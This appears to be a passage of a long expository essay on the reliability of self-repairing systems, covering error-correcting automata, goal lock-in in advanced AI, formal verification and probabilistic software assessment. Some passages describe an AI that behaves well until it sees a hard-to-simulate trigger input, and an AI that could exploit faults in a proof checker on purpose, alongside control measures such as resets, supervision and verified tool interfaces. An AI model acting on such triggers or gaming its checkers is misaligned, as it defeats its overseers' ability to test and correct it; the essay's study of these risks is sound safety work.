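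Self-repair is much harder along a single line of cells, because a cluster of errors then has only two ends, which move at random under a simple majority rule. Gács nevertheless constructed a noisy one-dimensional automaton that never loses all trace of its starting state, which many mathematicians had suspected was impossible. Groups of its cells act as the cells of a larger, more reliable automaton, whose cells are grouped in the same way, and so on without end. Each level corrects errors too large for the one below. The design is extremely complicated, and nobody has found a simple one.

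### Finite arrays

Any real machine is finite, and the result is different for finite grids. Suppose each of n cells errs independently with probability ε at every step. The chance that all of them err at once, which would turn a grid of zeros into a grid of ones, is εⁿ per step. Because that chance never falls, such an error eventually happens. More generally, if noise can take a finite automaton from any state to any other, its long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state, so even the single bit is lost.

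But "sooner or later" can be a very long time. In a ten-by-ten grid with an error rate of 1%, all the cells would err together about once in 10^200 steps. Simultaneous errors in fewer cells would destroy the bit long before that, but Gács notes that the lifetime still grows at least exponentially with the size of the array. If one enlargement makes the grid last ten times as long, nine more of the same size multiply its lifetime by another billion.

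Redundancy can therefore meet the aviation engineers' standard for any failure probability and any finite lifetime they choose. But under constant noise, a finite array has no chance of lasting for ever. A system that kept adding copies could have some chance of doing so, because its failure rate would fall over time.

In 1974 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described another kind of self-repair, in what he called self-stabilising systems, which return to correct behaviour from any state. One of his examples is a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should be allowed to act, for instance to use a shared printer. Each machine holds a number and can read only that number and its predecessor's. An ordinary machine may act if the two differ, and it then copies its predecessor's number. One special machine may act if the two are equal, and it then adds one to its own number,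 returning to zero after the highest allowed value.

At least one machine can always act, because if no ordinary machine can, all the numbers are equal and the special machine can. If there are more possible numbers than machines, the special machine eventually reaches a number that no other machine holds. It then has to wait until that number has travelled all the way round and replaced every other number. From then on, only one machine can act at a time.

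Dijkstra's proof guarantees that the ring will recover, but two machines might print at once while it is settling down, and it may never settle if new errors keep arriving. Toom's grid withstands constant errors but cannot recover once most of its cells are wrong, whereas Dijkstra's ring recovers even if every number in it is wrong. Both proofs hold only if errors change the stored values and not the rule each part follows. An AI that rewrites its own code can change the rule as well, so the proofs apply to it only if the part that does the correcting stays fixed.

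### Goals that last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply error correction to the goals of an advanced AI. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They don't predict that anyone will set up such an institution, but they worry that someone might set one up to pursue a bad goal.

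Their argument begins with digital storage. Written instructions leave many questions open. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. An AI that had discussed a goal at length with the institution's founders could answer new questions about that goal much later, and so could a digital emulation of a founder's brain. Either would be a file that computers can copy exactly.

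Error correction then protects the file from small hardware errors. If a stored bit flips with a probability of 1.5 in 100 billion per day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory, it would flip five or six times in a billion years, and its final value would be nearly random. If the system instead stores each bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value every day, an error lasts only when two copies flip on the same day. In a petabyte of data, which is 8 × 10^15 bits, this would still leave about two million wrong bits after a billion years. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the chance that any bit in the petabyte goes wrong in that time is about 0.01%.

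The daily repair matters as much as the copies. If nobody reset the five copies for a billion years, each would be about as likely to be wrong as right, and so would their majority vote.

The last step is to keep copies in many places. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, and no error-correcting code can recover them from what remains. But such events are usually local and easy to notice, so the institution could replace the lost copy from another site. Suppose each of five sites has a one in a thousand chance of losing its data on any given day, and the others replace it within a day. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five ever lose their data on the same day is about 0.04% over a billion years. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. With five copies at each site, this takes 25 times the original storage, which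 is little for the few files that define the goal.

Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation could survive most worldwide natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because dust would block the sunlight that crops need, but AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Deliberate attacks are harder to survive, because an attacker can target every copy at once. They therefore assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution and give it uncontested military and economic dominance. At the extreme, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch every person on Earth, though they expect far less would be enough.

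### What error correction assumes

Error correction works for discrete states. A signal that has drifted from 1 to 0.9 can be restored to 1, but a quantity that may take any value has no obvious correct level to return to. Almost all AI already runs on discrete numbers, so this is not much of an obstacle. The error threshold isn't much of one either, because ordinary hardware makes errors far less often than any of the theorems require.

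The third assumption, independence, is the most doubtful. Finnveden and colleagues find it reasonable for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances. Von Neumann's model also gives each gate the same chance of error whatever its inputs. Oestereich and Galvão (2018), in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations*, call this unrealistic in many situations. For example, identical copies of a faulty program all fail on the same inputs. Experiments can test whether more varied copies would fail independently.

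Voting also restores whatever the copies contained at the start, including any faults. If the founders specified the wrong goal, error correction would preserve that mistake. Formation Research, an organisation concerned about such lock-in, largely accepts the argument and looks for ways to prevent the lock-in. Its proposals include adding random noise to an AI's weights while it runs, and building in regular restarts that would give people a chance to regain control. But Formation Research overstates the case when it says that a digital entity could keep control without error "in perpetuity", because a fixed number of copies under constant noise will eventually fail, even if that takes a very long time.

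### Drift without hardware errors

The main objection is that error correction protects what a system has stored, but not what it concludes from new information. Ellen's perpetual learning machine, for instance, would keep changing even if its hardware never made an error. Finnveden and colleagues themselves note that an AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought, and that this might gradually change its goals.

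An AI that protects a nature reserve might read thousands of arguments over the years about what counts as nature, and conclude that a golf course does. It could make this mistake even if no bit had flipped and the computer had carried out every instruction correctly. If all the copies read the same arguments, they would all reach the same conclusion, so a vote among them would not catch the error.

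How likely this is depends partly on how the AI represents its goals. If they sit in a separate component, such as an explicit formula, learning might leave them alone. Human values seem to be spread over many intuitions and habits, so a new experience can shift them. Today's language models look more like humans, since their goals would be stored in the same weights as everything else they have learned, and training adjusts those weights. For example, training spread goblin metaphors through OpenAI's models without any hardware error.

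Finnveden and colleagues reply that some causes of drift in humans, such as ageing and social pressure, need not exist in AI. They suggest several defences against the other causes. One is to reset systems frequently to a state the institution has thoroughly tested. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original goals and tell it only what it needs to know. But someone has to write the briefing, and a slanted briefing could produce a slanted judgement. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief several copies in different ways, let some of them comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the decision.

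Frequent resets are impractical for work that requires years of accumulated knowledge, such as research. For such work, proponents of redundancy suggest that systems with less exposure to the material supervise the system doing the research and approve each new design. The supervisors might not understand every step, but they could block a catastrophic one.

They also propose votes among many copies with slightly different backgrounds, which work well against random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 5% chance of reaching a corrupted conclusion, the majority does so only about six times in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance that some argument would persuade all eleven, the overall risk is still about 1%, and adding copies doesn't reduce it.

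Tests could reveal some of these shared weaknesses in advance. The institution could put copies through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of changed goals. But some inputs are impossible to simulate. Nobody can currently produce the factors of certain very large numbers, but any computer can check them by multiplication. An AI could in principle behave well until it sees such factors and badly from then on, and no test would reveal this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears.

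If the institution still cannot tell how an AI would react to some kind of information, it could withhold that information from the AI. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress, since an AI that rarely meets anything new has little reason to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and they are less sure of this part of their argument than of the part about storage.

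The defences can make it harder for a system to repair itself. Resets erase what it has learned about its own faults unless someone preserves those lessons, and restricted inputs may hide evidence of new faults. Stagnation also works only for a limited time, because the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and an institution that had halted its technology too early would be unable to leave.

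## The view that proof can rule out malfunction

Redundancy does not help against a design fault that all the copies share. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification, can remove such faults before the program runs. Engineers have verified a few important programs this way, and some computer scientists want to do the same for AI. Their critics accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can specify and model an AI's behaviour in the world well enough for a proof to be useful.

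### A proof about a small program

For example, a program might take two whole numbers, a and b, with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, and find their midpoint by adding them, halving the sum and rounding down. Its specification requires the result, m, to be no smaller than a and no larger than b.

A tester would try some pairs of numbers and check the results. In a common 32-bit format, whole numbers go up to about 2.1 billion, which allows about 2 × 10^18 pairs. A computer that tested a billion pairs per second would need 73 years to finish.

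A proof covers every pair of whole numbers a ≤ b at once. The sum a + b is at least 2a and at most 2b, so half the sum lies between a and b. Rounding down to get m cannot take it below a, because a is a whole number. Therefore a ≤ m ≤ b.

The proof is correct, but the program can still fail. If a and b are both 1.5 billion, their sum is too large for the format, and on many machines it wraps round to about -1.29 billion. The program then returns about -647 million. The proof used a model in which numbers can be any size, but the real machine limits them. If the model included that limit, the proof would fail, which would alert the programmer. Computing a + (b - a)/2 instead solves the problem because no step can exceed b.

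### A kernel and a compiler

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of a small kernel always behaves as its specification requires. They described the kernel at three levels of detail, from an abstract specification down to the C code, and proved that each lower level does only what the one above allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop. The proof holds even if other programs on the machine are malicious.

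Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that remain true after every operation of the kernel. One of them is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and had to show for each that no kernel operation could break it. The proof of the C code exposed 144 faults. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had previously found 16.

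The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Roughly nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. They had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and some low-level assembly code were all correct. The researchers later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to parts of the start-up process, according to *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4.

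A compiler can introduce faults into a program that had none. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language with a proof that it does not do this. If the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so a proof of correctness doesn't show that a tool is useful.

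Some of CompCert's code has not been proved correct. An unverified algorithm decides which values to keep in the processor's fast storage, and a small verified checker then stops the compilation whenever the answer is wrong. The same arrangement would work if an untrusted AI produced the answers.

By the time of that description, the proof and the compiler had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives the figures as four person-years and 50,000 lines. Leroy still had to trust the formal definitions of the two programming languages, unverified components at either end of the compiler, the software that built it, and Coq.

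### Faults in verified systems

Researchers used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to test eleven C compilers, including CompCert. They found faults in all of them and reported 325 in total. In CompCert, six faults that silently produced wrong code were in a part that the proof did not cover. The formal model of the processor also left out a limit on the size of a number, much as in the halfway program, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor could not carry out. The next program in the chain caught them.

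In CompCert's verified middle stages, the testers found none of the faults they had found in every other compiler. According to seL4's website, they spent about six years of processor time testing a version from early 2011 and never got it to produce wrong code. Csmith later found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a comment on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*. These cases do not contradict the theorem, which allows the compiler to stop without compiling the program.

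Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 faults.

| Where the faults lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could make a request take effect twice, which the specification did not forbid |
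| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

In a study that took more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched the protocols specifically and found no faults in them. Unverified systems of this kind often have faults in their protocols, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. Most of the 16 faults they found elsewhere were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, where the programmers had made wrong assumptions about the outside world. The tests they built for these places detect 13 of the 16.

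Three of the faults were in the code that restarts a server after a crash, and two of them could crash the server again. A self-repairing system depends on this kind of code, so its designers would have to verify recovery as well as normal operation.

### The programme for AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components:

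- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

A world model is necessary because the important harms happen outside the computer. A verifier can look only at a medical AI's output to check that it never prints a dose above 50 milligrams, but to check that no patient comes to harm, the verifier needs a model of how the dose affects the patient.

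Each component comes in weaker and stronger forms. The world model might be a simulator that nobody understands, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have audited, or a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. A weak verifier is a set of ad hoc tests. Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier can use a finite amount of computation to bound the chance of failure. They compare the move from testing to theory with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

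Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than its makers. However clever an AI is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple machine can check a proof that no human could have found. They propose that AI systems write proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would run the code only if the proof passed a check. Similar checks would control drones, laboratories and DNA synthesisers. Further rules would govern changes to the rules themselves, which matters for any system that modifies itself.

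Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large neural networks directly, because their inner workings are too messy. They would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and a verification tool proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the network's training data. But most of what people want from a language model lacks the precise specification that addition has.

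### What researchers can verify now

Conventional code is the easiest part of an AI system to verify. Anthropic's compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most likely token, violated a simple requirement that a proof could in principle have covered. A proof could likewise cover the interface between an AI agent and its tools. A verified interface could block every command to delete a database unless a person had approved it, whatever the agent intended. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the field's priorities. The paper gives the example of a mechanism that provably stops an AI from sending data out without permission.

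Researchers can also verify small neural networks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, mentions the ACAS Xu family of networks, designed to prevent mid-air collisions involving drones. Verifiers can prove statements about what these networks advise over whole ranges of positions and speeds. They can also prove local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same if its input changes only slightly.

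One method passes ranges of values through the network. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2x - 3y + 1, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2. Its smallest possible value is 0.8 - 0.6 + 1 = 1.2, and its largest is 1.2 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs. The verifier then passes the range from 1.2 to 1.9 to the next layer and continues until it has a range for the final answer.

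Over many layers, the ranges can grow so wide that the final one proves nothing. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only their ranges has to allow for anything from -1 to 1. An exact method can avoid this problem by considering separately the cases where each neuron is on or off. However, 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of these early, which is feasible for small networks but much harder for large ones.

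According to *Science of Safe AI*, strong bounds are hard to achieve for large language models in practice. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because nobody has a formula for whether an answer is honest or advice is harmful. Statistical guarantees are easier to get for large systems, but they can miss rare failures and depend on assumptions about which inputs will arrive. In 2026, researchers can prove properties of some small networks and of the software around a frontier model, but they cannot prove that the model itself will generally behave well.

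### Specifications that leave out what matters

A proof rules out only the failures that the specification describes. If OpenAI had proved its training code correct, its models would still have learned to mention goblins, because the code worked as intended but the reward was badly chosen. Klein and colleagues anticipated the cynical objection that a verified program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They agreed that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users want. But their specification was a third as long as the C code and used simpler concepts, so people could check it more easily.

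This reply is weaker for a general-purpose AI. A formal definition of "harm" might be longer and harder to check than any program. Simple substitutes are risky too, because a capable system may satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a care robot required to keep its patient from falling could simply never let her out of bed.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials or that a chip stops working after a certain date. For broader properties, engineers could ask for more than safety requires, and other AI systems could look for cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. They also note, fairly, that other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for too. But a poor specification does more damage when it comes with a proof, because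 people are then more likely to stop looking for mistakes.

### Models and the physical world

Critics of the programme argue that proofs are about symbols, whereas an AI acts in a world that no set of symbols fully describes. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the rover Perseverance, which reached Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the program's logic but not the physical landing. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

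Biology is even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro would like AI systems to refuse any biochemical design without a proof that it is safe for humans. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, calls the modelling this would require "wildly past the state of the art". In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest possible living cells, and a human body has trillions of far more complex ones. A much more realistic goal is a synthesiser that cannot make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens, though the list would not cover new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a synthesiser among their near-term examples.

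Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be vague about what people will do, as long as it allows for everything they might do. Suppose a factory robot can stop within a quarter of a second and people never move faster than 8 metres per second. If the robot stops whenever anyone comes within 2 metres of its reach, it will be still by the time they get there. However, the robot will often stop unnecessarily, and *Science of Safe AI* warns that excessive caution can itself make a system less safe. A car that brakes for every possible pedestrian, for example, may cause a collision behind it.

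The model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If this is at most ε per step, then a policy proved safe for n steps within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 - ε)^n.

With an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. Keeping it at 99.9% over a million steps would require an ε of about one in a billion. The true figure may be higher, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the required accuracy quickly exceeds what anyone could establish by experiment.

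Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate models of the world were possible. This doesn't quite answer the critics, because the AI needs to understand only the parts of the world its own plan involves, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

Engineers can reduce the problem by checking the assumptions while the system runs. In a self-driving car, a monitor could detect heavy fog that the world model does not cover and hand control to a simpler backup system with a more modest specification, such as stopping safely. This works if the monitor detects the failed assumption in time and a safe fallback exists.

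Newer work focuses on models that an AI learns for itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and update both as the environment changes. It cites early results in which researchers measured how far the simpler version departs from what it represents. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision and then persist through later updates. In a system that repairs itself, a wrong model could therefore guide the repairs.

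### Hardware outside the proof

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Even a correct program can give a wrong result if the hardware corrupts its memory.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer by extending the proofs to the hardware. They want sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, along with mechanisms that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with the device. Each proof would rest on a simpler component below it. Someone would still have to establish that the chip in the machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden addition. This is hard to check by inspection because a modern processor has billions of transistors.

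Where bits flip at random rather than through an attack, voting among copies can correct what a proof about software cannot prevent.

### The cost of proof

Verifying seL4's 7,500 lines of code (by Trustworthy Systems' count) took about 11 person-years of work specific to that kernel. At the same rate, a million-line program would need nearly 1,500 person-years, and probably more, because each new feature can interfere with old invariants.

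Repairs add to the work of verification, since a proof about the old code may not apply to the new. Klein and colleagues added a simple new system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. A larger set of features took several months to design and write, and another one and a half to two person-years to verify. A system that patched itself every day could not have waited for proofs that took this long.

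Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle, though they acknowledged that fully automatic verification of code was still out of reach. In 2020, an OpenAI system could prove 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection, and in 2022 a Meta system reached 82.6%, but humans had already proved these theorems. By late 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so estimates based on how many hours human specialists need are out of date.

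The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof. Judging by these figures, AI that wrote the whole proof would remove more than nine-tenths of the specialised human labour. The remaining work would mostly be deciding what the kernel should do. AI could also redo the proof after each repair, which might make verification fast enough for a system that often changes its own code. Whether such a system could trust proofs about its own successor is a separate problem.

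Software proofs tend to be longer and shallower than proofs of famous conjectures, with thousands of dull cases, which should suit a machine. But a conjecture usually fits in a few lines that mathematicians have studied for years, whereas the specification of seL4 runs to 4,900 lines and changed about 300 times during the first stage of the proof. Roughly half of the changes at that stage related to faults in the design or its algorithms. AI can help people find such mistakes, but somebody still has to judge whether the final specification describes what they want.

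Faults in the checker also matter more when proofs are easy to produce. The checker does not depend on the proof writer's honesty, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Yet two of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found could make a verification tool accept incorrect programs. A human might never come across such a fault, but an AI that searches millions of possible proofs for one that passes could find it by accident or exploit it on purpose. Running several small, independently written checkers on the same proof would make this less likely.

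*Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the further problem that, if verified systems can do less than unverified ones, companies may not want them and a ban on everything unverified would be hard to maintain. Making proofs easier to produce would help only for tasks that people can specify. An open-ended assistant would remain more useful than any fully verified program that could replace it.

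### What a proof guarantees

A correct proof guarantees that no failure of the stated kind will happen while the stated assumptions hold. If A stands for all the assumptions together, including the accuracy of the model, then

P(failure of the stated kind) ≤ P(A does not hold).

If engineers are 99.9% sure that every assumption behind a proof will hold for ten years, the chance of the kind of failure the proof rules out is at most 0.1% over that period, however many operations the system performs. Unlike a test result, the theorem applies equally to the first operation and the billionth. But the assumptions can stop holding when chips wear out, operators install a different compiler, or the system rewrites code that the proof covered.

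Avižienis and colleagues can therefore accept every step of the proof of seL4 and still hold that no real computer is perfectly reliable, because the proof depends on assumptions, and estimating how likely they are to hold requires evidence from outside the proof.

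## The view that freedom from faults can be judged only as a probability

John Rushby, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study how to certify critical software, start from the uncertainty that remains after a proof. They hold that a program may well be perfect, and so never fail, but that an assessor can believe this only to a degree. That degree of belief is the program's probability of perfection.

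*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts a program as fault-free, or "perfect", if it has no faults that could cause failures of the severity in question. If the aim is to prevent crashes, an autopilot with a spelling mistake in its menu could still qualify. This is a much weaker standard than Yampolskiy's standard of zero bugs.

### The survival formula

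Regulators want to know that software will hardly ever fail, but most of their checks involve examining requirements and code without running the software. Aviation guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for software three levels less critical. Nobody expects these checks to find many faults, since finding many would discredit the development process. Rushby and colleagues argue that the checks raise confidence that the software has no faults, and that the probability of it running without failure follows from that confidence.

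Let p_nf be the probability of perfection, p_f the chance that the program fails on a single use if it does have a fault, and n the number of uses. A perfect program is certain to survive all n. A faulty one survives each use with probability 1 - p_f and, if the uses are independent, all of them with probability (1 - p_f)^n. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are gives

P(no failure in n uses) = p_nf + (1 - p_nf)(1 - p_f)^n.

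Suppose a program has a 0.9 probability of being free of faults (p_nf) and, if it does have faults, a 1/10,000 chance of failing on each use (p_f). The chance of no failure is about 0.99 over 1,000 uses, 0.94 over 10,000 and 0.900005 over 100,000. It never falls below 0.9, however long the program runs.

This is an answer to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's "just wait longer", at least for software that does not change. The program may have no faults, and each use without failure makes that more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is fault-free after n uses without failure is p_nf divided by the probability of surviving those uses. In the example, 10,000 uses without failure raise it from 90% to 96%, and 100,000 raise it to 99.9995%. The assessor's estimate of the failure rate falls accordingly, although the program stays the same. Reliability therefore levels off above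 zero, as it must if the probability of never failing is positive.

The 90% is the assessor's confidence that the program is perfect, not the share of runs in which it works. The floor doesn't cover the hardware, which wears out. The formula also gives no reason to think that p_nf is above zero. If it is zero, only (1 - p_f)^n is left, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, as the pessimists expect.

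The probability that a learned component is free of faults may be zero. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to overrule a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. They assume that such a classifier is imperfect, and cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors that found persistent errors. A language model is hardly a better candidate for perfection, since its specification is far vaguer. The conventional software around a model might be a better candidate, especially a small program with a simple job such as stopping a car.

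### Why testing cannot supply the confidence

Running a program and counting its failures can show how often it fails, but this takes too long when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

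Some programs can be tested faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. But flight control computers, where the requirement is strictest, receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

Testers could instead aim for a long run without any failure. If a program fails with probability p per use, the chance of N uses without failure is about exp(-Np). This drops to 5% when Np is about 3, so 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p takes about 3/p failure-free uses. That is 30,000 for a limit of one in 10,000, and three billion for one in a billion. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same rule but warns that it holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as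 the tests and the testers notice every failure. In one case he describes, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should mean to someone with no prior opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without failure, such an observer should put the chance of another t clean hours at

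t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours thus has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The chance goes to zero as t grows, because this observer spreads belief smoothly over all possible failure rates and gives no special weight to a rate of exactly zero. The starting assumption therefore already implies eventual failure, much as the usual lifetime models do. To end up with very high confidence, an assessor must have most of that confidence at the start.

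One possible source for such a probability is the record of the people and methods that produced the software. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) considers several similar systems, built by the same process, that have all run extensively without failing. But a short record is weak evidence. By the rule of succession, ten successes out of ten give the next product a 92% chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this kind of estimate was optimistic, because nobody knows how to measure whether two software projects are similar enough to compare. They also observed that if a proof of correctness contains a mistake, the program's failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

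Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a certain set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives are meant to exclude. Certifiers have decades of experience with aircraft software on which to base an estimate. Nobody has comparable experience with AI that rewrites itself, so any figure for it would be closer to a guess.

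### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, here a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify one, and choosing one for mathematical convenience can make the result unintentionally optimistic. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an alternative now called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

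For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a program is perfect and have no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. The program has handled r uses without failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will handle the next m. If a faulty version would fail with probability q per use, the chance is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 - q)^(r+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 - q)^r].

A fault with a large q would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and one with a tiny q would probably not cause any during the next m uses, so the worst value of q is in between. When r and m are both 1,000, that value is about 0.0007, which gives a 97.4% chance of no failure. For large numbers of uses, this worst-case chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to r.

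| Future uses, compared with past clean uses | Worst-case chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 99.6% |
| Equally many | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for assessors with more detailed beliefs. They confirmed that after a record with no failures, the long-run floor is the lowest probability of perfection compatible with those beliefs and that record.

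A single failure removes the floor, because a program that has failed is not perfect. In the example, the worst-case chance of future success then drops to zero, because the assessor never ruled out that a faulty version fails almost every time. Avoiding this requires further evidence about how often a faulty version could fail.

### Extending confidence step by step

A new aircraft type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, while its fleet might eventually make between 100 million and a billion flights. So few test flights add almost nothing to the floor on the probability of failure-free operation. Rushby and colleagues reply that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the fleet's whole life. If all goes well, those months support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

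In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) developed this idea for autonomous vehicles. They calculate how much more the vehicles can operate before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and call this the "confidence horizon". With the beliefs behind the table above, a limit of 2.6% would let the vehicles operate as much again as they already had. A growing fleet uses up this allowance sooner than one of constant size, so a regulator can control the risk by limiting the fleet's growth.

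The risk is highest early in a system's use, as Strigini (2025) illustrated in a workshop talk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger on the first flight of a new model then faces a risk of an accident of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk falls to about 1.5 in ten million, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

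This works for aircraft because people can ground the other planes after one crash. The stepwise method doesn't remove Yampolskiy's worry that the first failure could be unrecoverable, since it requires early steps small enough for people to survive any failure.

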